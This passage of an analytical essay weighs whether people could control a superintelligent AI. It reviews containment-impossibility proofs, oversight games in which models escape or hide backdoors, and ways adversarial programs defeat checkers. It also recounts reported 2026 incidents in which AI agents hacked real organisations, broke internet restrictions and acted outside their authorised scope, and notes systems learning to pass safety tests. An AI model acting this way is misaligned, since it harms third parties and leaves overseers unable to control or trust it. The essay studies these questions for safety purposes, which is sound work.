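The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned and spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. No individual debater's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

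Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, with around 51 words and 92 seconds per message. Normally it wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared under these limits, which nobody would impose outside an experiment. The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information, which fits Karnofsky's view that speed and quantity can matter more than genius.

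In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. This matters because giving to charity is a bigger commitment than moving a slider on a screen.

These are strong results about conversation, but they fall far short of showing power over a society. The participants had agreed to take part, and each heard from only one persuader. In an election, all sides could use AI, and their efforts might partly cancel out. People may also stop listening to a system they know is seeking power.

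Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The results do not clearly refute that either, because changing someone's mind about a policy doesn't test it, and a gift to charity tests it only partly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* nevertheless lists persuasion among the subjects on which events have overtaken their predictions or soon will.

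### Evidence from hacking

Hacking is a more direct way to gain power, since so much of society runs on computers. In September 2026, The Next Web reported on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they already trust. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

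The whole network was simulated, so the test shows what the model could and would do there, but not how a real attack would end. The Hugging Face attack shows that AI agents can also break into a real company. But once the owners notice a break-in, they can disconnect machines, change passwords and restore backups, so a break-in does not amount to lasting control. To hold power over a society, a system would have to keep winning against people who knew about it and were using their own AI systems to fight back.

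## Whether control can be proved impossible

The owners of a hacked computer can still unplug it, so skill at hacking does not establish premise 5, that no means of human control would work. Some researchers have tried to prove the premise with logic or mathematics. No later invention could get around a valid proof as long as the proof's assumptions held.

### The halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, made the best-known attempt. Their proof relies on Turing's result that no program can always tell whether another program will stop on a given input. Computer scientists call this task the halting problem, and Turing's result has a short proof:

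1. Suppose someone has written a program, Halt, that always gives the right answer in a finite time.
2. Use Halt to write another program, Contrary, whose input is the code of any program. Contrary runs Halt to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
3. Now give Contrary its own code. If Halt's answer is that Contrary will stop, Contrary loops forever. If Halt's answer is that Contrary will loop forever, Contrary stops.
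4. Halt is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

### From stopping to harming

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a checker, Harm, that always correctly decides whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. To show that nobody can write it, they construct a program called HaltHarm. It first runs some program T on an input I, in isolation, so that T cannot affect the outside world. If T finishes, HaltHarm then runs a routine that definitely harms people. The argument goes as follows:

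1. If T stops on input I, HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine and harms people.
2. If T never stops, HaltHarm never reaches the routine and harms nobody.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T stops.
4. Anyone who had Harm could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether T stops.
5. T and I could be any program and any input, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, Harm cannot exist.

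This proof is correct, and its result is a special case of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property that concerns what programs do and that some programs have and others lack. It states that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

To extend their argument from harmful programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues must also assume that a superintelligence could run any program, that the state of the world could supply it with any input, and that it could take at least one harmful action. They call a system containable only if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise.

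Under that definition, a superintelligence switched off and locked in a vault would not count as contained, even though it would harm nobody, because the vault would block its harmless actions too. So the theorem rules out a perfect way of sorting harmful actions from harmless ones, but not every way of preventing harm.

The assumption about running any program is also questionable. Turing remarked that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber can in effect carry out any program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that this hardly makes people unpredictable in principle, since they have reasons for choosing what to work through. Engineers could likewise build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. HaltHarm is dangerous only because it is certain to run the harmful routine once T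 finishes. If an AI were designed so that it could not run that routine, nobody would need to know whether T finishes.

Alfonseca and colleagues became more cautious between their preprint and the journal version. In the preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), they described containment as impossible in principle. In the journal version, they described "total containment" as impossible in principle, and added that in the best case people would face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when judging whether a machine is harmful. This is a large concession, because an error rate as small as anyone likes would be far better than most safety measures achieve.

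### Checking one program instead of all of them

CSER's main objection is that engineers need to check only the programs they intend to run, not every possible program. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers have proved that a whole operating system meets its specification, partly by writing its code to make the proof easier.

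In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose building AI from a limited set of operations that developers have already proved to be aligned, and requiring it to stop after a finite number of steps. The difficulty would be finding operations that stay safe when combined. Reading a file and sending an email may each be harmless, but a program that does both can leak a secret.

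The "busy beaver" problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues mention, supports this objection but also shows its limits. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping, and no general procedure can identify one. When their paper appeared, mathematicians had not settled the case of machines with five internal states. The record holder, found in 1989, stops after 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 rivals appeared to run forever and nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration completed the proof, and a computer checked it. People can therefore answer particular cases of a question that has no general solution, but this proof came 35 years after the record holder was found, and the machines involved were far simpler than any modern AI system.

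A proof about an AI system may also fail to cover later versions of it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends Rice's theorem to self-improvement, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether a system will still be safe after it modifies itself. A second AI supervising the first does not solve this, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI that needed auditing. CSER's objection seems to work here too, since developers could allow only modifications that they can check. The paper's response is that every such restriction makes the system less general, the checking slower, or the guarantee less exact.

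### Time limits and refusals

Real computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking the halting problem does not apply to them. A machine with m bits of memory can be in only 2^m states. If it runs for more than 2^m steps without new input, it must have repeated a state, and it will repeat the same loop forever. In principle, people could settle every question about such a machine by running it for long enough.

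Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows why this is little help in the worst case. He considers a gatekeeper that decides which of an AI assistant's programs may run. One action, which he calls opening the safe, is forbidden. If no program may run for more than T steps, the gatekeeper can reach a correct verdict by running each program in isolation for T steps. But no faster method is always right. A hostile program can run the gatekeeper's checking method on itself and then do the opposite of the verdict, opening the safe if it is "permitted" and doing nothing if it is "forbidden". The verdict is therefore wrong unless it takes roughly T steps to reach.

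In the worst case, the time an always-correct checker needs to check a program with m bits of memory grows in proportion to 2^m. With only 300 bits, 2^m is about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Watching a program without a time limit will eventually reveal any violation, but it cannot confirm that some safe programs are safe. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742. They know of no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so the program would pass any test of reasonable length.

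However, the gatekeeper can refuse any program it cannot verify, even if some of those programs are safe. Refusing the Goldbach program would do little harm. The hostile program does the opposite of the gatekeeper's verdict, so the only mistake in refusing it is to turn away a program that would have done nothing. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can meet all its requirements if it has a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse.

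Some widely used software already works this way. The Linux operating system runs an extension only if a checker called the eBPF verifier can prove it safe. In a method called proof-carrying code, every program arrives with a proof of its safety, which the receiving computer checks.

Some of the programs a gatekeeper refuses would have been useful. Pérez-Acle tested a very simple rule that admitted a small model machine only if it contained no instruction to open the safe. The rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but it admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states and only 47.3% of those with five. A more sophisticated rule would do better. Still, a company whose gatekeeper refused half of its AI's useful work would be under pressure to relax the rule, which is close to Vinge's argument that competition favours the less restricted machine.

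The gatekeeper also needs a precise description of what to forbid. Opening the safe is a definite event that a computer can recognise, but Pérez-Acle acknowledges that it does not model harm. An email might persuade someone to do something terrible even if the program that sent it performed no operation on any list of forbidden ones.

### Neural networks

These objections are most convincing for software that engineers write to be checkable. Today's AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. Developers choose the structure and the training method, but they do not design the finished network so that anyone can follow its reasoning, let alone prove things about it.

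The number of possible prompts is a bigger obstacle to proving a language model safe than the halting problem. The model produces each token with a fixed amount of arithmetic, so each step finishes. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Nobody could test them all, so a proof would have to cover enormous groups of prompts at once. It would also need an exact definition of a harmful answer. If the model can write and run its own code, the halting problem applies again to questions about that code.

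In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software behaves correctly, worked only for highly restricted kinds of program, such as those for scheduling trains. They considered it unusable for a superintelligence that takes in the state of the whole world. Pérez-Acle's November 2026 list of gatekeeping methods in use gives little reason to think this has changed. All the proof-based methods on it check ordinary programs. Neural networks appear only as checkers, for example when a trusted model reviews code from an untrusted one, and he describes the guarantees from such reviews as empirical. The list leaves out research prototypes, so more may be possible than it shows.

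Developers can use proofs to check some of an AI's work without understanding its network. An untrusted AI could write a program together with a proof that the program is safe, and a simple checker could verify the proof. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and a more capable AI would probably be better at finding them, so greater capability would help the overseers in this case. This approach seems promising for code with a precise specification. It does not help with advice, persuasion or scientific plans, because nobody knows how to state the property that needs proving.

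### An order to disobey

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that control is impossible for reasons beyond the halting problem. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop.

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway |
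| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder |
| Aligned | Works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet, and stops at the next rest area |
| Delegated | Waits for no order, and stops at a gym because it judges that the passenger would benefit from a workout |

He claims that none of the four can provide both safety and control with complete certainty. To argue against explicit control, he imagines giving the AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has not followed the order. He concludes that the AI is not under control in either case.

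Under delegated control, the AI makes the decisions. Yampolskiy objects to Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. He argues that these improved people would not be us, so an AI that served their wishes might well override ours. He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

The paradox is logically sound, but it shows only that nobody can obey a contradictory order. A soldier whose officer shouted "Disobey!" could not obey either, but the officer would still be in command. If an AI replied that the order made no sense, and then shut down when someone told it to, it would be under control in the sense that matters for premise 5. The paradox also does not depend on intelligence. Yampolskiy accepts that a simple program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable,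 so he needs some other reason to think that a superintelligence would not be.

His point about delegated control is correct, though it follows from the meaning of "delegated". He offers no proof for implicit or aligned control. He sketches a curve on which control falls as capability rises, and concedes that a system somewhere on it could be very beneficial and pose only a limited risk. He adds that a controllable AI would still be dangerous if malicious people controlled it. This is true, but that danger is misuse, which would exist even if premise 5 were false.

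### Uncontrollable by definition

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, a paper on the philosophy archive PhilArchive, claims that superintelligent minds are uncontrollable by definition. His argument has ten steps, which reduce to four:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than every human.
2. To control it, someone must limit what it can do.
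3. Only something at least as intelligent as a superintelligence can limit what it does.
4. A human who controlled a superintelligence would therefore be at least as intelligent as it, which contradicts the definition.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the third premise is not part of any usual definition of superintelligence, including Good's. Rudnick gives a counterexample to the general rule that only an equal or greater intelligence can limit another: the fungus *Ophiocordyceps* takes over an ant's muscles and makes the ant bite into a leaf. He therefore applies the premise only to superintelligence. He suggests that limits may stop working beyond some threshold of intelligence, but admits that the reason is unknown. The premise is a claim about how machines would behave, and nobody can establish it by examining a definition.

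Rudnick supports the claim by comparing control to a game of chess against AlphaZero, a program that no human can beat. He says a person could win only by cheating, for example by taking days over each move while the program had minutes, or by getting help from a stronger computer. But he also says that the only rules in the real world are the laws of physics, and by those rules neither tactic is cheating. People who build an AI can decide how fast it runs and what it can connect to before they turn it on.

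Rudnick considers two further objections. People might give an AI a goal while its intelligence is still near the human level, and it might keep that goal as it became superintelligent. A superintelligence might also consent to some limits. He replies that neither would be "significant" control, which must last as long as the AI does. The AI might change its mind, or a cosmic ray might alter a bit in its memory and change its goal.

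This reply undermines his third premise. A cosmic ray could also disrupt limits set by an overseer far more intelligent than the AI, so greater intelligence would not give the overseer significant control either. By the same standard, nobody significantly controls a car. If Rudnick made uncontrollability part of the definition of superintelligence, his conclusion would follow, but it would only fix the meaning of a word. We would still have to find out whether people could build a machine that fits the definition.

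### Certainty and probability

Yampolskiy insists on complete certainty because a single failure could mean extinction. He is less definite about what is possible in a later paper, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), where he calls the solvability of the control problem one of the most important open questions in AI safety. He writes that people can at best hope to show "some non-zero probability of safe behavior", and compares the task to proving that a particular pit bull is safe around everyone.

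People have never had proof that their control of dogs, aircraft or nuclear weapons cannot fail. Even for the risk of igniting the atmosphere, Compton's limit was three in a million. Practical control has always meant making failure unlikely enough, and the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues does not rule out making the chance of error as small as anyone likes.

Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that checking is fairly easy when nobody is trying to defeat the checker. He generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs among the longest, which had 24 instructions. Running every program for 64 steps missed two unsafe ones in the whole collection, and 128 steps missed none.

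But when he wrote a program specifically to defeat each of eight checkers, only the checker that ran the program for the full time limit gave the right verdict. The other seven were wrong at every time limit he tried. A superintelligence that wanted to escape would look for programs its overseers misjudge rather than submit random ones, so a low error rate in ordinary tests might be a poor guide to how they would fare against it.

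Small risks also add up. Suppose a checker wrongly approves one harmful program in a million, and the AI submits a million harmful programs a day. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through on the first day is about 63%. A gatekeeper can avoid this problem by approving only programs that it can prove follow a safety rule, if people can state the rule exactly and the gatekeeper itself has no faults.

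The proofs establish that no human or machine can build a checker that sorts every possible program into harmful and harmless without error. Any plan for control that depends on such a checker will fail. But premise 5 requires every plan to fail, and the proofs don't rule out plans that restrict what the system can do or reject anything that can't be verified.

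## Means of control when the system is more capable than its overseers

The proofs leave room for some kinds of control, so premise 5 becomes a practical question of how well each kind would work as a system's lead in ability over its overseers (the capability gap) grows. Nobody has tested any method on a superintelligence, so the evidence comes from games between AI models and from incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted without authorisation.

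### Four kinds of control

The most direct method is to limit what a system can do. Developers can run it on an isolated network, keep passwords and payment details away from it, or require a person to approve certain actions. Some of these limits hold however intelligent the system is, since no software can use a network its computer is not connected to. But people have to set the limits up correctly and leave them in place. A more capable system would probably find more of their mistakes, and its owners would have more to gain from removing limits. *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar, 2016) notes that isolating an AI seems to defeat the purpose of building it, because people want to hear its answers. A persuasive enough system could use those answers to influence whoever reads them.

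Developers can also try to shape a system's goals, mainly through training, an effort researchers call alignment. If alignment worked perfectly, the capability gap would matter much less, because nobody would need to outwit a system that shared their goals. But a goal can be harmless in a weak system and dangerous in a strong one. Agar repeats Bostrom's example of an AI with the goal of making people smile. A weak system could do little except tell jokes, so developers watching it would see nothing wrong, but a superintelligence could paralyse people's faces into permanent grins.

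People, or AI systems they trust, can watch what a system does and correct it. These overseers don't always need to be as capable as the system, since a proof is often easier to check than to find. But a reviewer who cannot follow a research plan can judge only whether it looks sensible. Reviewers also need practice. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less AI research, they could lose the expertise to find problems and the opportunities to fix them. They also report, citing OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, that recent generations of AI have already become harder to oversee.

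Finally, people can shut a system down. They don't need to understand how it works, but somebody has to notice the problem, know where every copy is running and have the authority to stop them all. A more capable system might conceal the problem for longer, and it would probably be doing more important work. Switching off a system that runs a country's power grid, for example, could kill people, so its owners would hesitate.

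Developers usually combine these methods. If three independent safeguards each stopped 90% of dangerous actions, only one in a thousand would get past all three. But a capable system might get past all of them for the same reason, such as being able to tell when people are testing it, and the combination would then be little better than a single safeguard.

### Keeping systems narrow

A system could be far better than people at one thing and still be fairly easy to control if it did nothing else. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, treats capability, generality and autonomy as separate properties that developers could increase independently.

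Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, proposes something similar in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He wants systems that focus on particular problems and have limited autonomy. His main example is medicine. Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of very difficult published cases, while doctors managed about 20%, though they had to work without colleagues or reference books. A system like this could be superhuman at diagnosis and still be unable to run a company or write its own successor.

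Suleyman argues that narrow systems would be easier to contain and align. He is much less confident about a general system that keeps improving itself, because people would have to contain and align it "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity". Every laboratory and government would have to do this, and he says nobody he has met has a reassuring explanation of how they could.

The proposal relies on boundaries between subjects, which may not hold. A system that can only design proteins could still be dangerous, and one that is brilliant only at AI research could start the self-improvement loop. One of Suleyman's own examples is an AI companion for everyone that would help people learn, handle everyday tasks and be more productive. That job is broad, and doing it well would require both general knowledge and some freedom to act.

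He also acknowledges that developers of less safe systems could move faster. This competition may be a bigger problem for narrow AI than the capability gap, because a customer who can rent one general system for every task has little reason to buy twenty specialised ones unless the law or the price favours them.

### Aguirre's slow executive

Aguirre is more pessimistic in *Control Inversion* (2025), which argues that people could not control superintelligence if they developed it the way they now develop AI. By his definition, meaningful human control requires that people can understand what the system is doing, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

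A system that people could switch off at any time but could not understand would not meet this demanding standard. Evidence that people cannot have meaningful control in Aguirre's sense is therefore not always evidence for premise 5.

He illustrates the problem with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of the rest of the company. If the executive goes home for eight hours, the staff have 400 hours to work, or ten 40-hour weeks. A one-hour meeting lasts more than a working week for everyone outside it. In the newsletter Import AI's account of the story, the company gradually finds ways to work around the executive.

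If an employee needs approval and the executive takes ten minutes to reply, for the employee the wait lasts over eight hours. Even staff who want exactly what the executive wants will start making decisions without asking. Aguirre uses this to argue that alignment would not be enough for control, because the differences in speed and complexity would make human control of even a perfectly aligned superintelligence impossible or meaningless.

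The volume of work also makes oversight difficult. Reading the ten trillion tokens a day that Chan and colleagues estimate for OpenAI would take roughly 60 million people, each reading for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute.

But executives control companies without reading everything, by setting budgets, appointing auditors and checking samples. People can also slow an AI down by running it on fewer chips or making it stop and wait for a decision, whereas the slow executive seems unable to slow the company. A rival who doesn't wait will get more done, so Aguirre's argument depends heavily on competition. He lists competition as a separate obstacle, along with pressure to delegate and the possibility that AI systems will spread by themselves.

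He allows that developers might in theory build a controlled superintelligence by using formally verified systems, taking extreme care and expanding capability gradually. But he thinks this would require them to reverse nearly all of their current priorities.

His best-known claim is that a superintelligence would absorb power rather than grant it. The first company or country to build one would soon lose control of it, and would have determined only who released it. If he is right, even a selfish competitor would be wrong to race to build one. But AI gives its owners a great deal of power before it reaches that point, and a company that has profited from every previous improvement will find it hard to believe that the next one will be different.

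### Measuring oversight across a gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much a capability gap weakens oversight. They set language models against each other in four games, each between an overseer, called the Guard, and an opponent trying to get past it, called Houdini.

They gave each model two ratings, one for its results as a Guard and one for its results as a Houdini. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

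1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. A Guard that is 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues measured the models' general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A gap of 400 points means people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times as often as the weaker one's. The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the system is 400 points more capable than the original overseer.

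| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the other model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

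These estimates already assume that developers use nested oversight as well as they can. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. This makes the capability gap at each step smaller than if the first model oversaw the last directly, but every step has to succeed.

For example, suppose a task favours the overseer, so that a Guard has a 400-point lead over a Houdini of equal general ability. Suppose also that the system is 800 points more capable than the first Guard, and that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. If the first Guard oversees the system directly, in a single step, it is 400 points behind.

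| Number of steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are much better than one, but with eight, the extra chances of failure outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. If the Guard had no advantage at equal ability, adding steps would only make failure more likely.

Some results are encouraging. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, extra general ability helped the overseers more than the systems they were overseeing. In Backdoor Code it helped Houdini more, but mainly because stronger models were better at writing faults that worked, not at hiding them. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start and favour it more as general ability increases.

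The percentages are not forecasts for real systems, because the models were following instructions to misbehave, the hidden faults were often obvious to humans, and pretending to escape in a story is very different from escaping. The experiments tested only single steps, so the results for nested oversight were calculated rather than measured. But the games show that the effect of a capability gap varies a lot between tasks, which neither optimists nor pessimists usually allow for.

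Oversight may also have to work many times. If each new generation of AI carries an independent 10% risk of a permanent loss of control, the chance of keeping control falls below half by the seventh generation. If the risk is 1%, this takes 69 generations. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how often people take the risk as well as how large it is.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, and then moved to contain them. In the nine days between the start of the attack and that discovery, a single system working at fifty times human speed could do more than five years of a person's work.

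Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reads the incident as a serious warning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that the agents acted as a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He accepts that nobody was hurt and economic damage was minimal, but argues that more capable agents with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. METR found that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, which makes the incident seem less sinister. It also illustrates the instrumental argument well, since the agents attacked a real company in pursuit of an ordinary goal.

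Anadolu Agency reported in July that three of Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, and that software planted by one of the models had run on 15 systems. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July. They happened partly because Anthropic had set the tests up wrongly. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry.

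The companies then slowed some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

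These measures did not prevent another incident. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which the company's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

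OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. In this case, people found the problem before the public could use the model.

All these systems were far below superintelligence, yet they acted outside their instructions, so a dangerous loss of control does not require a very large capability gap. But people stopped them. The developers still controlled the computers their models ran on, and they were willing to lose weeks of work. A more capable system might take away that control, and competition might make developers less willing to lose time, although the pauses suggest that competitive pressure does not always prevail.

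### Slowing development

Pacing, as Amodei calls it, does not require anyone to outwit a superintelligence. People would agree to develop AI more slowly while the capability gap is still small, and use the time to improve the other methods. In his September essay he proposes three steps:

1. AI companies give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
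2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks. They can learn a lot from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. He also fears that within six to twelve months, agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack could take over much of the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

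*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) suggests principles for a law, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* reports that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. The proposals would also let the government block models it considered unsafe.

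Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days. Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* reports that it has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that the company will use the delay to improve security, having found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The Romanian news site Digi24 reports that Anthropic has also postponed the internal use of one advanced model and moved some staff to safety work, and that it plans to move another 100.

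A fixed wait in each turn of the self-improvement loop would have a larger effect if the loop sped up. Training a leading model now takes about three months, so a 14-day wait lengthens each turn by roughly 15%, and a 90-day wait doubles it. If training time fell almost to zero, a 14-day wait would limit the loop to 26 turns a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to four. Under Ord's theorem, a minimum time per turn would rule out infinite growth in a finite time, but it would not limit how much more capable each new model could be.

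Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could restrict how far capabilities may rise within a given period, or let companies continue only if they monitor their automated research well enough. They also want ways to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres, and isolated networks for some tests and uses of AI that does research. They warn that a government could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except one it favoured.

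All of this depends on companies and governments following the rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the September proposal and promised that his company would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed it too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down* reports that he thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, but that research itself was unlikely to slow. Withholding capabilities would do little to prevent a loss of control inside a company, where all the test incidents began.

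Verification has also begun, though imperfectly. Six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, with privileges similar to employees'. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says AI companies don't show evaluators everything employees can see, to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that mandatory audits would have much effect unless someone could act on a bad result.

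Other critics want development to stop. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes people can build it safely. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei does not explain why he believes it can be built safely. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this, but a company may find it hard to conclude that its own product is unsafe. However, a ban would need the same kind of verification as a slowdown, and the incentive to break it would be at least as strong.

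### Why people might expect a solution

Agar thinks it is rational to proceed on the assumption that people will solve the control problem. He accepts that people could probably do little to stop a superintelligence that formed the goal of killing everyone. But he says this does not show that anyone is likely to build such a system, and he accuses Bostrom of conflating the two claims.

Agar distinguishes unsolved problems that people have good reason to expect to solve from those they don't. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Nobody knew exactly how to reach 600, but engineers knew roughly where the answer would come from, and they have since passed that distance. Nobody has a comparable reason to start building cages for a live *Tyrannosaurus* brought back by time machine. Agar compares the control problem to extending the car's range, because he expects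 progress in AI to supply the solution.

Agar's main reason is that AI systems will become capable agents gradually. He describes Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as a clumsy agent. It could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. When the show ended, somebody switched it off. Agar expected people to be well protected while machines slowly gained the ability to act in the world, and he thought the first capable agents would probably be friendly.

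Agency has developed step by step, and the incidents of 2026 gave people warnings while doing fairly little harm, but they do not support his prediction about friendliness. The comparison with batteries is also incomplete, because 600 kilometres is a fixed target. Control methods have to keep up with systems that are improving too, so they could get better every year and still fall further behind. Unlike a battery, an AI system can also learn to pass its safety tests without being safe.

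Still, control probably improves with experience. Developers learn from each incident which safeguards failed, and the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that they can act on a warning. But an agent broke through its restrictions in September, two months after the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that they do not always learn quickly enough.

AI might help overseers learn faster how to control more capable systems. Chan and colleagues cite *Automated weak-to-strong researcher*, an April 2026 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, as a case in which AI systems found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts did. The problem was how to use a weaker model to train a stronger one, which is closely related to overseeing a system more capable than its overseer. If AI can do this kind of research well, a faster self-improvement loop could also bring faster progress in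 controlling AI.

This is an important reason for hope, but success on such a problem is fairly easy to measure, so a machine can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to score whether a system would stay honest once it became powerful enough to escape punishment. People would also have to trust the AI doing the safety research. Chan and colleagues say that how to use AI reliably for oversight is still unsolved, and warn that a misaligned system could corrupt the development of its successors.

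### Whether there would be a second attempt

People usually learn to control a technology by fixing it after it fails. Engels and colleagues warn that people may get only one chance with the first superhuman systems. If such a system escaped and became more powerful than its makers, they could learn exactly what had gone wrong and still be unable to fix it.

Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares controlling a superintelligence to landing a spacecraft on Mars. Engineers can test the craft on Earth, but they can only approximate the conditions it will meet. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost on arrival in 1999. The book argues that keeping a superintelligence under control would be like the hardest space missions, but more difficult.

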